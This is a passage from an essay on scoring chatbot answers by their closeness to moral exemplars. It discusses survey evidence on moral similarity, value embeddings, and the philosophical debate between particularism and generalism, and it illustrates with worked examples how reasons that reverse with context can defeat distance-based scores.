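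Each student rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of cases on a 7-point scale. Verheyen and Peterson told them to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but did not name any respects in which to compare the cases. The students also chose which of the five principles should apply to each case, or "none". They chose principles first in version A of the survey and rated similarity first in version B. After excluding students who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or admitted making too little effort, the researchers had 173 responses to version A and 219 to version B.

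They turned the average ratings into maps by multidimensional scaling. This technique places each case in a space with a few dimensions so that the distances between cases match the ratings as closely as possible. The usual measure of misfit is called stress:

$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(f(s_{ij})-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two cases on the map, and $f(s_{ij})$ is the distance that corresponds to their rated similarity. In three dimensions the stress was 0.088 for both surveys. Maps made from random numbers had an average stress of 0.140, and stress had to be below 0.092 to conclude that the ratings had some structure, so the surveys' maps passed narrowly. They passed more clearly in a second test, which compared them with maps made from shuffled versions of the students' ratings.

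On the three-dimensional maps, the two cases for each principle were close together, even in survey B, where the students rated similarity before seeing the principles. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases did not form separate groups.

The intended principle was also the most popular choice for every case:

| Case | Intended principle | Chose it (survey A) | Chose it (survey B) |
|---|---|---|---|
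| Design improvements in cars | Cost-benefit | 58% | 68% |
| Cost of carbon emissions | Cost-benefit | 46% | 55% |
| *Challenger* disaster | Precautionary | 86% | 82% |
| Whether a solvent causes cancer | Precautionary | 86% | 79% |
| Ten Mile Creek basin | Sustainability | 75% | 76% |
| Biodiesel in transport | Sustainability | 73% | 76% |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 83% | 81% |
| Fracking in Denton, Texas | Autonomy | 69% | 78% |
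| Broadband in North Dakota | Fairness | 65% | 66% |
| SpaceX launchpad | Fairness | 62% | 59% |

Only 9% of the students chose the intended principle for all ten cases. This figure makes agreement look weaker than it was, because a single different answer was enough to exclude a student. If the students had answered each case independently at the rates in the table, only about 3% would have matched on all ten.

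### A stable average from weak agreement

Verheyen and Peterson estimated the reliability of the average similarity ratings at 0.99 in both surveys, which means another group of the same size would produce almost the same averages. But the average correlation between two students' ratings was only 0.29 in survey A and 0.23 in survey B.

These figures are compatible because averaging many people's ratings cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person. If the average correlation between two people is $\bar r$, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of $n$ people:

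$$R=\frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

With 173 people and a correlation of 0.29, $R$ is 0.99. With 17 people it is still 0.87, close to the 0.88 that Verheyen and Peterson found when they drew samples of that size. So we should expect high group reliability from a large group even when its members agree only slightly. The same figures imply that a typical student's ratings would correlate at about 0.5 with the group average.

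Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness rather than different views of morality. The median student took 26 minutes to read ten cases, choose ten principles and make 45 comparisons. Students rated each pair only once, and might have given quite different ratings a week later. Without a repeat survey, we can't tell how much of the difference between two students reflects their values.

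A measure built on the average would be repeatable but would poorly reflect how any one person sees the cases. It would also need many raters. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, between 30% and 50% of the maps failed at least one of the two tests, depending on the survey and the number of dimensions. With 40 students, 9% to 28% failed, and with 80 students, 1% to 14% did. A panel of 20 experts, like the one Feng and colleagues consulted about legal questions, might therefore be too small.

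The structure also mostly disappeared when Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case for each principle. Picking one case from each of the five pairs gives 32 possible maps, and most were no better than maps of shuffled ratings. They infer that the structure is mostly local. The students reliably noticed that the two cases in a pair belonged together, but there was less of a pattern in how far apart they placed the pairs.

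The test with five cases may be too harsh. Five cases have only ten distances between them, and a map in two or three dimensions can fit almost any ten ratings quite well. Shuffled ratings would therefore fit well too, which makes real structure hard to detect. But the full maps of ten cases represented small differences more accurately than large ones. If similarity between answers works the same way, an evaluator could put some trust in a finding that an answer is very close to an exemplar, but much less in a finding that an answer is moderately far from it rather than very far.

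### Whether the students were answering the same question

In a 2017 review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette predicted that such ratings would be meaningless. Citing Goodman, she asks in what respect people should compare the cases. One person might compare them by how catastrophic the consequences could be, and another by how fair they are. Their ratings would then measure different things under the same label, so averaging them would make no sense. Lokhorst makes the same objection and lists more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that someone might have in mind.

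Peterson replied in 2018 that the critics were unfamiliar with multidimensional scaling. Researchers use the technique when they don't want to fix in advance the respects in which cases are compared. They collect overall similarity ratings first and then look for dimensions that explain them. Peterson also doubts that people could compare cases accurately along dimensions someone else had chosen.

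The 2020 results answer the extreme form of the objection, since unrelated ratings would not have grouped the right cases together in both surveys. But a reliable average does not show that the students shared one concept of moral similarity. If half of the students in each survey had compared the cases by their consequences and the other half by fairness, the two surveys would still have produced much the same map.

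A further analysis by Verheyen and Peterson assumed that the students shared a set of dimensions but differed in how much weight they gave each one, with weights similar to the attention weights in Nosofsky's exemplar model. No student had a weight close to zero on any dimension, although we might expect such weights if some students had ignored fairness or consequences entirely. Students whose ratings fitted the common map badly tended to choose unintended principles more often, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. This suggests that some of the differences in the ratings reflect differences of moral opinion and not just noise.

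The wording of the cases is a bigger worry. Shrader-Frechette objects that Peterson's book describes its cases in so little detail that the descriptions give away the answer. The case about greenhouse gases doesn't mention costs, fairness or autonomy, so it is unsurprising that most people chose sustainability. The 2020 study reused some of those cases, and Verheyen and Peterson concede the general point about one of them, the *Challenger* case. They expect that it would have moved into a gray area between the precautionary and cost-benefit principles if it had included figures for the cost of postponing the launch.

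The study shows that people can recognize the similarity between cases that researchers chose to illustrate the same principle. It is weaker evidence that cases outside a survey fall into such neat groups. Chatbot users describe their own situations, often briefly and from one side, and a missing fact could put a question near the wrong exemplar.

Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles, when four or six would divide the space just as well. Peterson's set is open-ended, and Verheyen and Peterson accept that one could argue for merging autonomy and fairness. Professional philosophers did not always agree on how to apply the principles. Shea notes that only 41% of those in Peterson's earlier survey applied the sustainability principle to a climate change case that the book treats as a paradigm for it.

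### From a map of cases to a verdict

Even a perfect map of this kind would not measure whether an answer is acceptable. Each point is a situation in which someone has to choose, and the region it falls in shows which principle applies. Launching *Challenger* and postponing the launch are two options in the same situation, so they share a point. Advice to flatter Ana and advice to be honest with her also share a point, because both respond to the same question. An evaluator could use Peterson's method to find which principle applies, but would still have to judge each answer by that principle.

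The principles might not settle that judgment, since each gives only a necessary condition for an action to be right. Under the fairness principle, an action that causes unfair inequalities is wrong, but it doesn't strictly follow that an action without them is right. Shea also finds that Peterson's discussions of real problems still require weighing competing considerations, though in other forms, such as disputes about which paradigm case is most similar.

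What people think can also differ from what is right. Verheyen and Peterson accept that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from descriptive facts alone, so to get from ratings to advice, they also have to assume that people's judgments of similarity are, on average, reasonably accurate. The survey can't test that assumption because it has no independent record of how similar the cases really are. High reliability doesn't establish accuracy, since a group can be consistently wrong. The group in this study came from one course at one university, and 78% of the students invited were men.

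Shrader-Frechette objects that Peterson presents similarity ratings as a guide to what is right but declines to say whether the majority's opinion is a good approximation to the correct one. Verheyen and Peterson also make the more modest suggestion that the map can show whether people are consistent, which avoids this problem. Someone who considers two cases morally similar but applies different principles to them may be failing to treat like cases alike. An evaluator could therefore use similarity ratings to flag pairs of verdicts for a second look, without assuming that either verdict is correct.

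### Learning values from similarity

Judgments of similarity might still help a machine learn what people value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with short descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on morality, honesty, fairness or one of seven other scales.

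They then simulated a learner that knew nothing about the actions except how similar they were to each other. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of several actions and received a reward close to the action's average human rating. It could practice on only 25 of the actions. In a second phase, it had to choose among the other 25 without feedback, so it could rely only on their similarity to the actions it had tried.

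Such a learner predicts the value of a new action $a$ from its similarity to the actions $x_i$ that it already knows:

$$\hat y(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\text{sim}(a,x_i)$$

The learner sets the weights $\alpha_i$ from feedback. Exemplar-distance scores have a similar form, except that the evaluator fixes the weights in advance. The good-minus-bad score, for example, gives the closest good exemplar a weight of 1, the closest bad one −1, and every other exemplar 0.

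For each of 20 language models, the researchers measured how closely its similarities matched people's. GPT-4 matched best, with a correlation of only 0.40, and the worst models scored 0.06. Learners whose similarities were more like people's did better on the unfamiliar actions. The correlation between a model's match with people and the learner's average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. For difficulty it was −0.24, perhaps because what is hard for one person is easy for another.

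While still learning, the better-matched learners also earned more reward for morality (a correlation of 0.36), but they took slightly more actions that scored below 50. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions scored just under 50, and that the better-matched learners took far fewer very bad actions.

A control experiment compared people's similarity ratings with a measure based only on description length. On unfamiliar actions, a learner using the human ratings averaged 71 out of 100 for morality and chose about 18 immoral actions in 1,000 rounds. The learner using length averaged 52 and chose about 438. Length is a very weak baseline, but the result shows that ordinary similarity ratings contain usable information about morality.

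They do so even though the raters judged only how similar two actions were, not how morally similar. Similarity was assumed to be the same in both directions. The list of actions may partly explain the result. By my count of the published list, 23 of the 50 begin with "Demand" or "Refuse", and many of those are obviously unreasonable, such as demanding an Oscar for having won a Golden Globe. A learner that has been punished for a few demands will therefore do well if it avoids the others.

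Similarity is less helpful for some other pairs of actions. In one pair, a parent stops coloring with a son who has lost his crayons, and a guest stops bringing wine to a friend's game nights after learning that the friend is recovering from alcoholism. In both, someone gives up a shared pleasure because of something the other person did or said, but the parent's action is petty and the guest's is considerate.

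Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose actions directly, after reading the descriptions and the earlier rewards. Most averaged less than one immoral action, and the correlation between how well they matched people and how much reward they earned was only 0.10. Models that already have a good deal of information about which actions people approve of gain little from learning by similarity, at least when the actions are this simple.

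These results fit the broader argument in *Concept Alignment*, by Rane, Bruna and colleagues, that AI systems and people must share concepts before anyone can align their values. But the simulated learner received feedback on bad actions as well as good ones. Many exemplar-distance scores use only good exemplars, so they lack the feedback on bad actions.

### Embeddings trained to represent values

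If ordinary embeddings mix values with topic and style, researchers could try to train one that represents only values. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such an embedding, called UniVaR, in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*. They took 87 values from established surveys and theories and had language models write questions to elicit them, such as whether to put your own needs before your community's. Paraphrasing brought the total to about 21,000 questions, which they translated into 25 languages and put to language models. They then translated the answers back into English so that an answer's language would not reveal where it came from.

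UniVaR's training treats each combination of model and language as having its own set of values, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese count as different sources. The training pulls together the embeddings of answers from the same source and pushes apart those from different sources. In tests on new questions, UniVaR identified the source of an answer 20.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best ordinary embedding and 0.8% for guessing. On questions that had little to do with values, such as requests for computer code, its accuracy fell to about 2.6%, which suggests that it doesn't rely mainly on writing style.

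Distances between these embeddings sometimes correspond to recognizable differences in values. ChatGPT's answers in English and Chinese were far apart. In one example, about vaccination, the English answer stressed freedom of choice while the Chinese one stressed social responsibility. Answers in German, French and Spanish were close together.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues point out that UniVaR does not measure how adequate a model's alignment is, and it couldn't, because of how it is trained. If a model gives one user good advice and another user terrible advice in the same language, the training pulls the two answers together because they have the same source. An evaluator who used UniVaR to compare answers with exemplars could therefore give a high score to a bad answer from the model that wrote the exemplars, and a low score to a good answer from another model.

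## The argument that moral reasons reverse with context

Anyone who builds a measure of moral similarity has to decide whether each feature counts for or against an answer, and by how much. For instance, an evaluator who rewards closeness to honest exemplars assumes that honesty will improve the next answer too. Some philosophers think we can't rely on any feature in this way. The best known of them, Jonathan Dancy, defends holism about reasons, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. He also defends particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on a supply of moral principles. The denial of particularism is called generalism.

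A moral principle can be absolute or contributory. An absolute principle against lying makes every lie wrong, while a contributory one means that lying always counts against an act, though something more important may outweigh it. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a set of contributory principles, including duties to keep promises, to be just and not to cause harm. An exemplar-distance score assumes that each feature always counts in the same direction, so it requires something like Ross's view, though not absolute principles.

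### From holism to particularism

Dancy gives a short version of the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Selim Berker's lecture handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) separates out many of the premises. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Reasons for belief vary with context. If an object looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue.
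2. Ordinary reasons for action vary too. The illegality of an act is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that interferes in private life.
3. It would be strange if moral reasons worked differently, especially since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones.
4. So a feature that makes one act morally better can make another worse, and make no difference to a third.
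5. Moral principles pick out features that always count the same way, or that always settle the matter.
6. So moral judgment does not depend on a supply of moral principles.

Berker doubts that philosophers accept the claim about belief as widely as Dancy supposes. Some would say the red appearance is still a reason to believe the object is red, but that what you know about the drug outweighs it. It is also much less clear that a change of context could reverse our reasons for believing that 1 + 2 = 3.

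Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad*, rejects the comparison between reasons for belief and reasons for action. If you break a promise because of an emergency, you still owe an apology, so the reason to keep the promise still has an effect after it is outweighed. An outweighed reason for belief may have no remaining effect. If the two kinds of reason differ in this way, they may differ in others.

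Dancy also has examples that don't depend on the comparison with belief. Borrowing a book normally gives you a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks it gives you none if it turns out that the lender stole the book from a library. When a child squashes worms for fun, Dancy thinks the child's pleasure is a reason against doing it, although pleasure usually counts in an act's favor. These examples support holism better than the comparison does, because readers can judge them directly.

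Holism is a claim about what is possible, as Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Under holism, features can reverse with context, but some might in fact count the same way in every case.

### How context can change a reason

Holists have terms for the effects of context. Ridge and McKeever illustrate several of them with a funny remark, and Berker adds the last term in this table. The examples of an attenuator and a flipper are invented.

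| Term | What the fact does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favorer | It is a reason for the act | The remark is funny |
| Enabler | It allows another fact to be a reason | The audience will appreciate the joke |
| Disabler, or defeater | It stops another fact from being a reason | The remark is offensive |
| Intensifier | It strengthens a reason | The mood is too somber |
| Attenuator | It weakens a reason | Half the audience has heard the joke before |
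| Flipper | It turns a reason for the act into a reason against it | The speaker is telling staff that they have lost their jobs |

A reason that reverses is easy to confuse with one that is outweighed, because either can change the verdict. Hooker imagines stealing a stranger's change because it is the only way to phone for an ambulance. The theft is right, but Hooker thinks that stealing still counts against it and the emergency counts for more. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith first published in 2000, has a similar example. We judge that someone was wrong to break a promise, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Breaking a promise may have counted against the act throughout, even as our verdict changed.

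An evaluator can in principle handle outweighing by giving the more important feature a heavier weight. But if a feature's valence changes, no fixed weight is right in every case. Only a reversal breaks the assumption that valence stays the same. Disabling is less serious. When a feature stops counting in an answer's favor, a fixed positive weight gives the answer undeserved credit, but the feature doesn't make the answer worse.

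A rough way to tell whether a feature's moral effect has been outweighed or reversed is to imagine the case without that feature. Phoning for the ambulance without stealing would have been better, so stealing still counted against the act. A hanging that nobody enjoyed would be less bad than one that amused a crowd, so the crowd's pleasure made it worse. This test is unreliable when a feature has side effects. In OpenAI's example, the sleepless user who wanted to fly to Iceland might be better off with a less useful list of flights, but perhaps only because a useful list makes a dangerous trip more likely.

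Dancy rejects the opposite test, in which we ask what a feature would contribute if no other feature mattered. The test is like judging a football player's contribution to a win by imagining the match with no other players on the field.

### What an experienced judge knows

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy explains what people can learn from moral experience if features vary this much. Dancy says a good judge knows a range of ways in which a feature can matter, with "no common element, no limited set of paradigm cases". He compares this to knowing the word "and", which does not join two separate statements in "two and two make four" or "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers understand these sentences without measuring their similarity to a standard use of "and".

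This view contradicts the exemplar approach, which gives an evaluator only a limited set of paradigm cases to work with. Dancy does think that other cases can be useful. If cruelty mattered in one situation, it may well matter in another, so a judge should check whether it does, but not conclude that it must. An evaluator who accepted this could use exemplars as reminders of what to look for in a new answer, but could not measure the answer's acceptability by its closeness to them.

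### How anyone could learn the word "right"

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that particularism would make moral words impossible to learn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their reasoning. Philosophers on both sides generally accept that there is no moral difference without some non-moral difference. So if we had a complete non-moral description of each possible right act, $N_1$, $N_2$, $N_3$ and so on, then any act that fitted one of these descriptions would have to be right:

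$$\text{for every act }x:\quad (N_1x\ \text{or}\ N_2x\ \text{or}\ N_3x\ \text{or}\ \dots)\ \rightarrow\ x\text{ is right}$$

Particularists can accept this, because an endless list of complete descriptions explains nothing and is not a moral principle. But people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible unless the descriptions had something in common. Whatever the descriptions shared would link non-moral features to rightness, so it would give us a moral principle.

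Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, replies that people can learn moral concepts from instances without relying on similarities that only a generalist could accept. He draws on Rosch's research on typicality. People may learn the typical features of right acts, and recognize an unusual right act because it has enough of them. Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks could help explain how people classify moral cases without rules. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, disputes this.

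In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) defends this reply by pointing out that people identify typical birds faster than atypical ones. That is weak evidence, since Armstrong and colleagues found the same effect for well-defined categories, whose members do share a feature.

Tsu has a better argument about similarity itself. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemical composition, but people consistently call both jade. Whether they count as similar depends on how we measure similarity. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think it incredible that people would consistently apply one moral word to acts with nothing in common, but Tsu objects that the three do not say which measure of similarity they are using.

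Dancy's reply makes particularism more compatible with using exemplars than the remark about paradigm cases suggests. If people recognize right acts by features that typical right acts have, resemblance to typical right acts is some evidence that an act is right. Dancy could answer that the relevant resemblances still change from case to case. But that makes it harder to explain how one case can resemble another more closely than a third does, and Guarini doubts that Dancy's particularism can explain this.

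### Putting the context inside the reason

Several generalists think Dancy's examples seem to show reversals only because he leaves out part of each reason. On Hooker's account, your whole reason for believing an object is red is that it looks red and you believe conditions are normal. After taking the drug, you have a different reason, so nothing has reversed. Hooker treats moral cases the same way. He holds that sadistic pleasure always counts against an act and other pleasure always counts in favor. Keeping a promise, on his view, always counts in favor if what you promised is permissible and nobody coerced or deceived you into promising it.

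Garrett Cullity sets out related arguments by Joseph Raz and Roger Crisp in the first half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002). Raz thinks that if a consideration is a reason in one situation but not in another, something must explain the difference. Whatever explains it is relevant to evaluating the act, so he thinks it must be part of the reasons. Crisp uses virtue terms to explain the differences. Lying is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not, as when players bluff in a game, but dishonesty always counts against an act.

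Dancy objects that the extra conditions play a different role from the reason. If you promised to help, your promise is a reason to help. The fact that nobody forced you to make it allows the promise to be a reason, but isn't a further reason to help. If we keep adding such conditions, we end up with a description that is guaranteed to contain a reason somewhere.

Cullity adds an analogy about explanation. Suppose birds damage the grapes in a vineyard, and they would have done less damage if nearby trees had flowered before the harvest. If the trees never flower that early, it would be odd to explain this year's damage by saying that the trees didn't flower early. In the same way, you might have no reason to go to the pub if you would enjoy it maliciously, but the absence of malice is not normally part of your reason for going.

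Cullity also rejects the last step of Raz's argument. Malice can be a reason against telling a cruel joke, even if the lack of malice is no part of the reason to tell a kind one. So whatever explains the difference between the two cases can still be a reason, but it need not be part of the reason that counts in favor in one case and against in the other.

The two sides can agree about what to do in every case and still disagree about whether some facts belong in the reason or in its background, so neither can settle the dispute by pointing to a case. Dancy worries that the list of conditions will keep growing, but Berker replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four for any of Dancy's examples. Ridge and McKeever report a different worry, that the same reason will rarely occur twice if each one includes too much of its context.

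Crisp's version is easier to test because it makes definite claims about the virtues. Dancy's counterexample is that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but the act is no better for it. That seems right to many people, though a generalist could say that the consideration still counts a little in the act's favor and that helping a torturer counts against the act far more. Rebecca Stangl takes a position between the two, holding that a virtue such as mercy can make an act worse if it leads to injustice, but that vices always count against an act.

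### Reversals that follow rules

McKeever and Ridge, and separately Pekka Väyrynen, also reply to Dancy that particularism does not follow from holism, because the changes in valence might themselves follow rules. Suppose that pleasure is good unless it is malicious. Pleasure then has no fixed valence, just as holists say, but one short principle covers every case. Kant may have thought of happiness this way, as counting in favor of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law.

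Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit all our reasons would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a non-malicious pleasure, it is no accident that the principle fits. They also defend principles by arguing that wise people can judge well in a wide range of new situations only because reasons, enablers and disablers are limited in number and combine in regular ways. Critics respond that even wise people may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances, so we need not explain such an impressive skill.

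McKeever, Ridge and Väyrynen give what seems to me the most damaging reply to Dancy's argument, because they accept the examples and still show that the conclusion doesn't follow. But their reply does not establish generalism. Even if someone could write down rules for every reversal, moral judgment might not depend on those rules, and Dancy's more cautious form of particularism is the view that it doesn't.

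Cullity defends a weak particularism on which some features count for or against an act depending on context, while others always count the same way. Enjoyment is of the first kind, but inflicting suffering on someone for your own enjoyment always counts against an act. If we have to hurt an evil megalomaniac to save the world, it may be right to hurt him for that reason, but Cullity thinks it would still be wrong to do it for fun.

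Cullity calls a feature such as enjoyment a *presumptive reason*, which counts in favor of an act unless it is undermined by a conflict with another norm that a good person would recognize. For example, malicious enjoyment conflicts with the norm of giving people what they need, and enjoyment of domination conflicts with the norm against forcing people to act against their will. So a few norms can explain many of each other's exceptions. Dancy accepts that some reasons may be fixed but thinks there are too few for morality to depend on them. Hooker thinks that if some reasons are fixed and others vary with context, neither side wins the debate.

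Berker objects that Dancy's particularism may not be coherent. As Ridge and McKeever explain it, particularists usually deny that there is a finite formula for working out which features are reasons, or one for working out from those reasons whether an act is right. Berker argues that someone who denies both has no clear notion of a reason left, because "counts in favor" becomes a metaphor that nobody can explain. Particularists could accept a formula for combining reasons, but Berker thinks this would commit them to many exceptionless principles.

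The charge is serious, but it doesn't obviously refute particularism. A juror can understand that a fingerprint counts toward guilt without having a formula for combining evidence, and particularists may say the same about moral reasons. They would still need to explain what the juror understands.

### Reasons that normally count one way

Margaret Little writes that any feature can matter morally against the right background, even the color of a shoelace or the day of the week. This makes it hard for particularists to explain why pain is more closely connected to wrongness than the color of a shoelace is. Dancy's solution is that some features are default reasons, which "arrive switched on" but can be switched off. Pain counts against an act without help from the context, while the color of a shoelace matters only if something else makes it matter.

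In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) argue that this distinction collapses. Suppose pain counts against an act unless it is part of an excellence, such as an athletic achievement, or is a deserved punishment. We could equally say that pain counts against an act only if it is neither of these. Any reason that a disabler can switch off also needs an enabler, namely the absence of all its disablers. The only true defaults would then be reasons that never vary. This objection is probably not a serious problem for evaluators. They need to know which features usually count for or against an act, and features can have a usual direction even if there is no deep difference between defaults and other reasons.

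Little and Mark Lance developed a fuller account. They treat "lying is wrong" like "tigers have stripes", which is true even though a tiger might be born without them. Such a generalization holds in privileged conditions, and we understand the exceptions by comparing them with the normal case. In the board game Diplomacy, where players form alliances and betray them, lying does not count against a move. To understand why, we have to know that the players agreed to the game in a setting where lying normally does count, whereas we can understand why lying is normally wrong without knowing about the game.

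McKeever and Ridge object that this asymmetry is too easy to find. To understand why a feature isn't a reason in one case, we always need some idea of how it could be a reason in another. They think the asymmetry is more interesting when a feature's valence reverses. On a retributive view of punishment, pain can count in favor of punishing someone, and we can understand that only if we already know why pain is normally bad. They argue that deception, by contrast, can stop counting against an act but never counts in favor of one. The reason to bluff in poker is that it raises your expected winnings, not that it deceives anyone. If they are right, some of the standard examples of reversal are only examples of disabling.

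In the second half of Cullity and Holton's paper, Richard Holton proposes principles with an implicit "that's it" clause. If an act is a lie and that's it, meaning that no other principle overrides the one against lying, then the act is wrong. An evaluator might want such a clause for cases like the shop chatbot that copied a good answer about refunds and then leaked a confidential instruction. The copied part would have been acceptable on its own.

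Views of this kind are much more compatible with using exemplars than full particularism is. Little says that we understand unusual cases only "by reference to a paradigm that carries the privileged valence", which gives paradigm cases the role that Dancy denies them. An exemplar could serve as the paradigm, and closeness to it would be evidence that an answer is acceptable whenever conditions were normal in the relevant way.

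But privileged conditions don't have to be common. Ravi Thakral, who treats moral principles as generalizations of this type, gives the example "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", which we accept although most mosquitoes don't carry the virus. An evaluator can therefore know that a moral generalization is true in this sense without knowing how often exceptions will come up.

### What the rival views mean for a distance score

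If Dancy is right, no fixed formula can measure an answer's acceptability from its features. Using separate exemplars for each prompt would reduce the problem but not remove it. Berker's objection, if it succeeds, forces particularists to accept some principles, but this does not help an evaluator, because a distance score can fail under generalism too.

Hooker and Crisp hold that the features that always count the same way morally are whole reasons, such as keeping a promise that nobody obtained by force, or virtues such as honesty. Text similarity can easily miss these. Suppose a user's brother threatened her until she promised to lend him money. "You promised, so you should lend it to him" may be nearly identical to a good answer about a promise made freely. An evaluator would have to measure the whole reason, including the part that appears only in the user's question.

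Reversals can make the score wrong even when they follow a simple rule. If pleasure is good unless it is malicious, a score that always rewards pleasure will be wrong about malicious pleasure. The evaluator could change the weight on pleasure whenever malice is present, but that means applying a moral principle, which scoring by closeness was supposed to avoid.

Cullity's view is more useful because an evaluator could penalize features that always count against an answer. If Stangl is right that vices never change their valence, that is another reason to include bad exemplars. But some of these features will be hard to detect. Cullity's main example depends on a person's motive for causing suffering, which the text of an answer may not reveal.

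The best case for the score comes from Lance and Little. For each exemplar, an evaluator could record the conditions in which its features count in the normal way. Listing cheap flights helps someone planning an ordinary trip, so the evaluator would use exemplars with flight lists only for ordinary trips. The sleepless user would not meet this condition, but somebody would have to notice that before calculating any distances.

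## What reversing reasons do to a distance score, and how common they are

A reason that reverses can make a distance score rank bad answers above good ones. Suppose a man asks the chatbot on his family's shared calendar where his sister is this evening. Let $C$ be 1 if the answer conceals where she is, and 0 if it tells him. Let $H$ be 1 if he means to harm her, and 0 if he doesn't. The chatbot should normally tell him, but not if he is dangerous:

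| Answer $(C,H)$ | He means no harm | He means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him | (0, 0): good | (0, 1): bad |
| Conceals it | (1, 0): bad | (1, 1): good |

The two good answers average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do the two bad ones. All four are 0.71 away from that point, so a prototype score is the same for good and bad answers.

An evaluator who keeps only (0, 0) as an exemplar does worse. The other good answer, (1, 1), is 1.41 away from it, while both bad answers are only 1 away. Adding a bad exemplar doesn't help. If the evaluator stores (1, 0) as bad, the good answer (1, 1) is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 0), and the bad answer (0, 1) is closer to (0, 0).

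Changing the weights on $C$ and $H$ can't solve the problem either. If an answer's score is $v=aC+bH+k$, then

$$v(0,0)+v(1,1)=a+b+2k=v(1,0)+v(0,1)$$

The good answers have the same total score as the bad ones, so they can't both score higher than both bad ones.

Storing both good answers works, because each is 0 away from an exemplar and each bad answer is 1 away. The evaluator can instead add a third feature that is 1 when $C$ and $H$ match. The good answers then average to (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the bad ones to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so a prototype score separates them. But if (0, 0, 1) is the only exemplar, the other three answers are all 1.41 away, and the other good answer ranks above the bad ones only if the new feature has more weight than the others. The new feature is also a moral rule ("tell him unless he means harm"), which somebody has to think of in advance.

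The table doesn't prove that concealment switches from counting against an answer to counting for it. Suppose concealing something always lowers an answer's score by 1 point, and exposing someone to harm lowers it by 3. If the brother is harmless, telling him scores 0 and concealing scores −1, so the chatbot should tell him. If he is dangerous, telling him scores −3 and concealing still scores −1, so the chatbot should conceal. Concealment counts against the answer in both cases, but in the second the danger to his sister outweighs it. A distance score that counts only $C$ and $H$ fails whether concealment reverses or is outweighed.

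### How many exemplars the evaluator needs

Real answers have more than two features. In the worst case, changing any one feature changes the verdict, so every good case has only bad cases next to it. A rule that copies the verdict of the nearest exemplar then needs every possible case in its collection. Otherwise, at least one missing case differs in only one feature from a stored case with the opposite verdict, and the rule gets it wrong. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ cases, or 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty. An evaluator who stores only good exemplars needs half as many exemplars.

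Exceptions that follow a pattern require far fewer exemplars. Suppose concealing something is normally wrong, but any of nine other features makes concealing right and telling wrong, and several of these features together have the same effect as one. There are still 1,024 cases, but 20 exemplars are enough. The evaluator stores one answer that conceals and one that tells for the ordinary situation, and another such pair for each exception. A new case with three of the exceptions differs from the nearest exemplar with the correct verdict in two features, and from every exemplar with the wrong verdict in at least three.

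Those 20 exemplars work only because the evaluator keeps everything else about them the same. Suppose instead that the good exemplar tells the brother, in a friendly style, where his sister is, while the bad one conceals her location in a formal style that differs in eight other features. A friendly answer that wrongly conceals her location differs from the good exemplar in one feature and from the bad one in eight, so the rule accepts it.

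Particularists and their critics in effect disagree about which of these situations is more like morality, since many critics think exceptions are few and combine in regular ways. An evaluator needs to know how many exceptions apply to the questions in the test, but doesn't have to settle the general dispute.

### What exemplars for the same question fix

Per-prompt exemplars avoid much of this difficulty because they share the new answer's context. If the brother has threatened his sister in his message, every exemplar for that message has $H=1$. The good exemplar is (1, 1), so an answer that conceals her location has distance 0 and one that reveals it has distance 1. Answers to harmless brothers don't affect the score. If eight of ten yes-or-no features describe the user's situation and two describe the answer, the evaluator only has to distinguish four kinds of answer for each question.

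Whoever writes the exemplars still has to notice the threat, and can't if the message doesn't reveal it. If 99 harmless brothers and one dangerous one send the same message, the same exemplars apply to all of them, and the evaluator has to decide what the chatbot should tell the whole group.

Within an answer, though, persuasive writing still makes sound advice better and unsound advice worse. If the exemplar is both sound and persuasive, and each feature counts equally, the distances are:

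| Answer | Actual rank | Distance from exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and persuasive | Best | 0 |
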